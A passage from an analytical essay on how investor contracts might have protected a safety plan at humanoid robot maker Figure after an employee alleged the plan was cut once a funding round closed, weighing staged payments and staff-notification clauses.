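If events happened as Gruendel describes, the investors wanted to see a safety plan, and Figure cut it after they invested. This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about covenants. Figure had a reason to take the plan seriously until the round closed, after which the investors had much less influence unless Figure needed to raise money from them again.

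The investors may not have cared much about the plan. Investors normally ask to see one when checking a company, and they might be content to know that a document exists. After the round closed, they owned shares that could rise if the robots reached customers sooner. The complaint is therefore better evidence that investors ask about safety than that they would insist on it.

The allegation also isn't evidence of an early launch. In September 2026 Figure reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household tasks (56%) in homes where it had not trained them. Adcock said in November that he hoped a robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but that Figure would sell to consumers only after proving that its robots were safe and reliable. If Figure did cut its safety work, the people most exposed so far are probably its own employees, 700 to 800 of whom work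 on a campus with well over a thousand robots, according to Adcock.

Figure may also face pressure from its own spending. In September 2026 it agreed to a computing deal worth an initial $3.5bn, about three times what it raised in its 2025 round. Like Anthropic's bills for computing capacity, that spending would give Figure a reason to find customers soon, whatever its investors' contracts require.

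All three companies are American, and nobody has reported that their founders would have personally owed investors money for missing a target. These companies are therefore a poor guide to humanoid robot makers in China, where a founder may have to buy back an investor's shares if the company doesn't go public by a deadline. A Chinese founder in Adcock's position might face more pressure to sell robots after receiving the investment, because that deadline would still be ahead.

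Figure's investors could have kept some of their influence by paying in instalments. If they had held back $200m of the $1bn until an outside engineer confirmed that Figure had carried out the plan, cutting the plan would have put that $200m at risk. Gruendel could then have told his bosses what each change might cost. The investors' contracts aren't public, so they may already contain a similar condition.

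A clause about staff would be a less burdensome protection. Some of the biotech contracts that Robinson and Stuart studied named the people who had to work on a project. An investor in a robot maker could require the company to report within a few days if its head of safety left, and to let the investor speak to that person. In Gruendel's case, the investors would then have heard about the dispute in September, two months before he filed his lawsuit.
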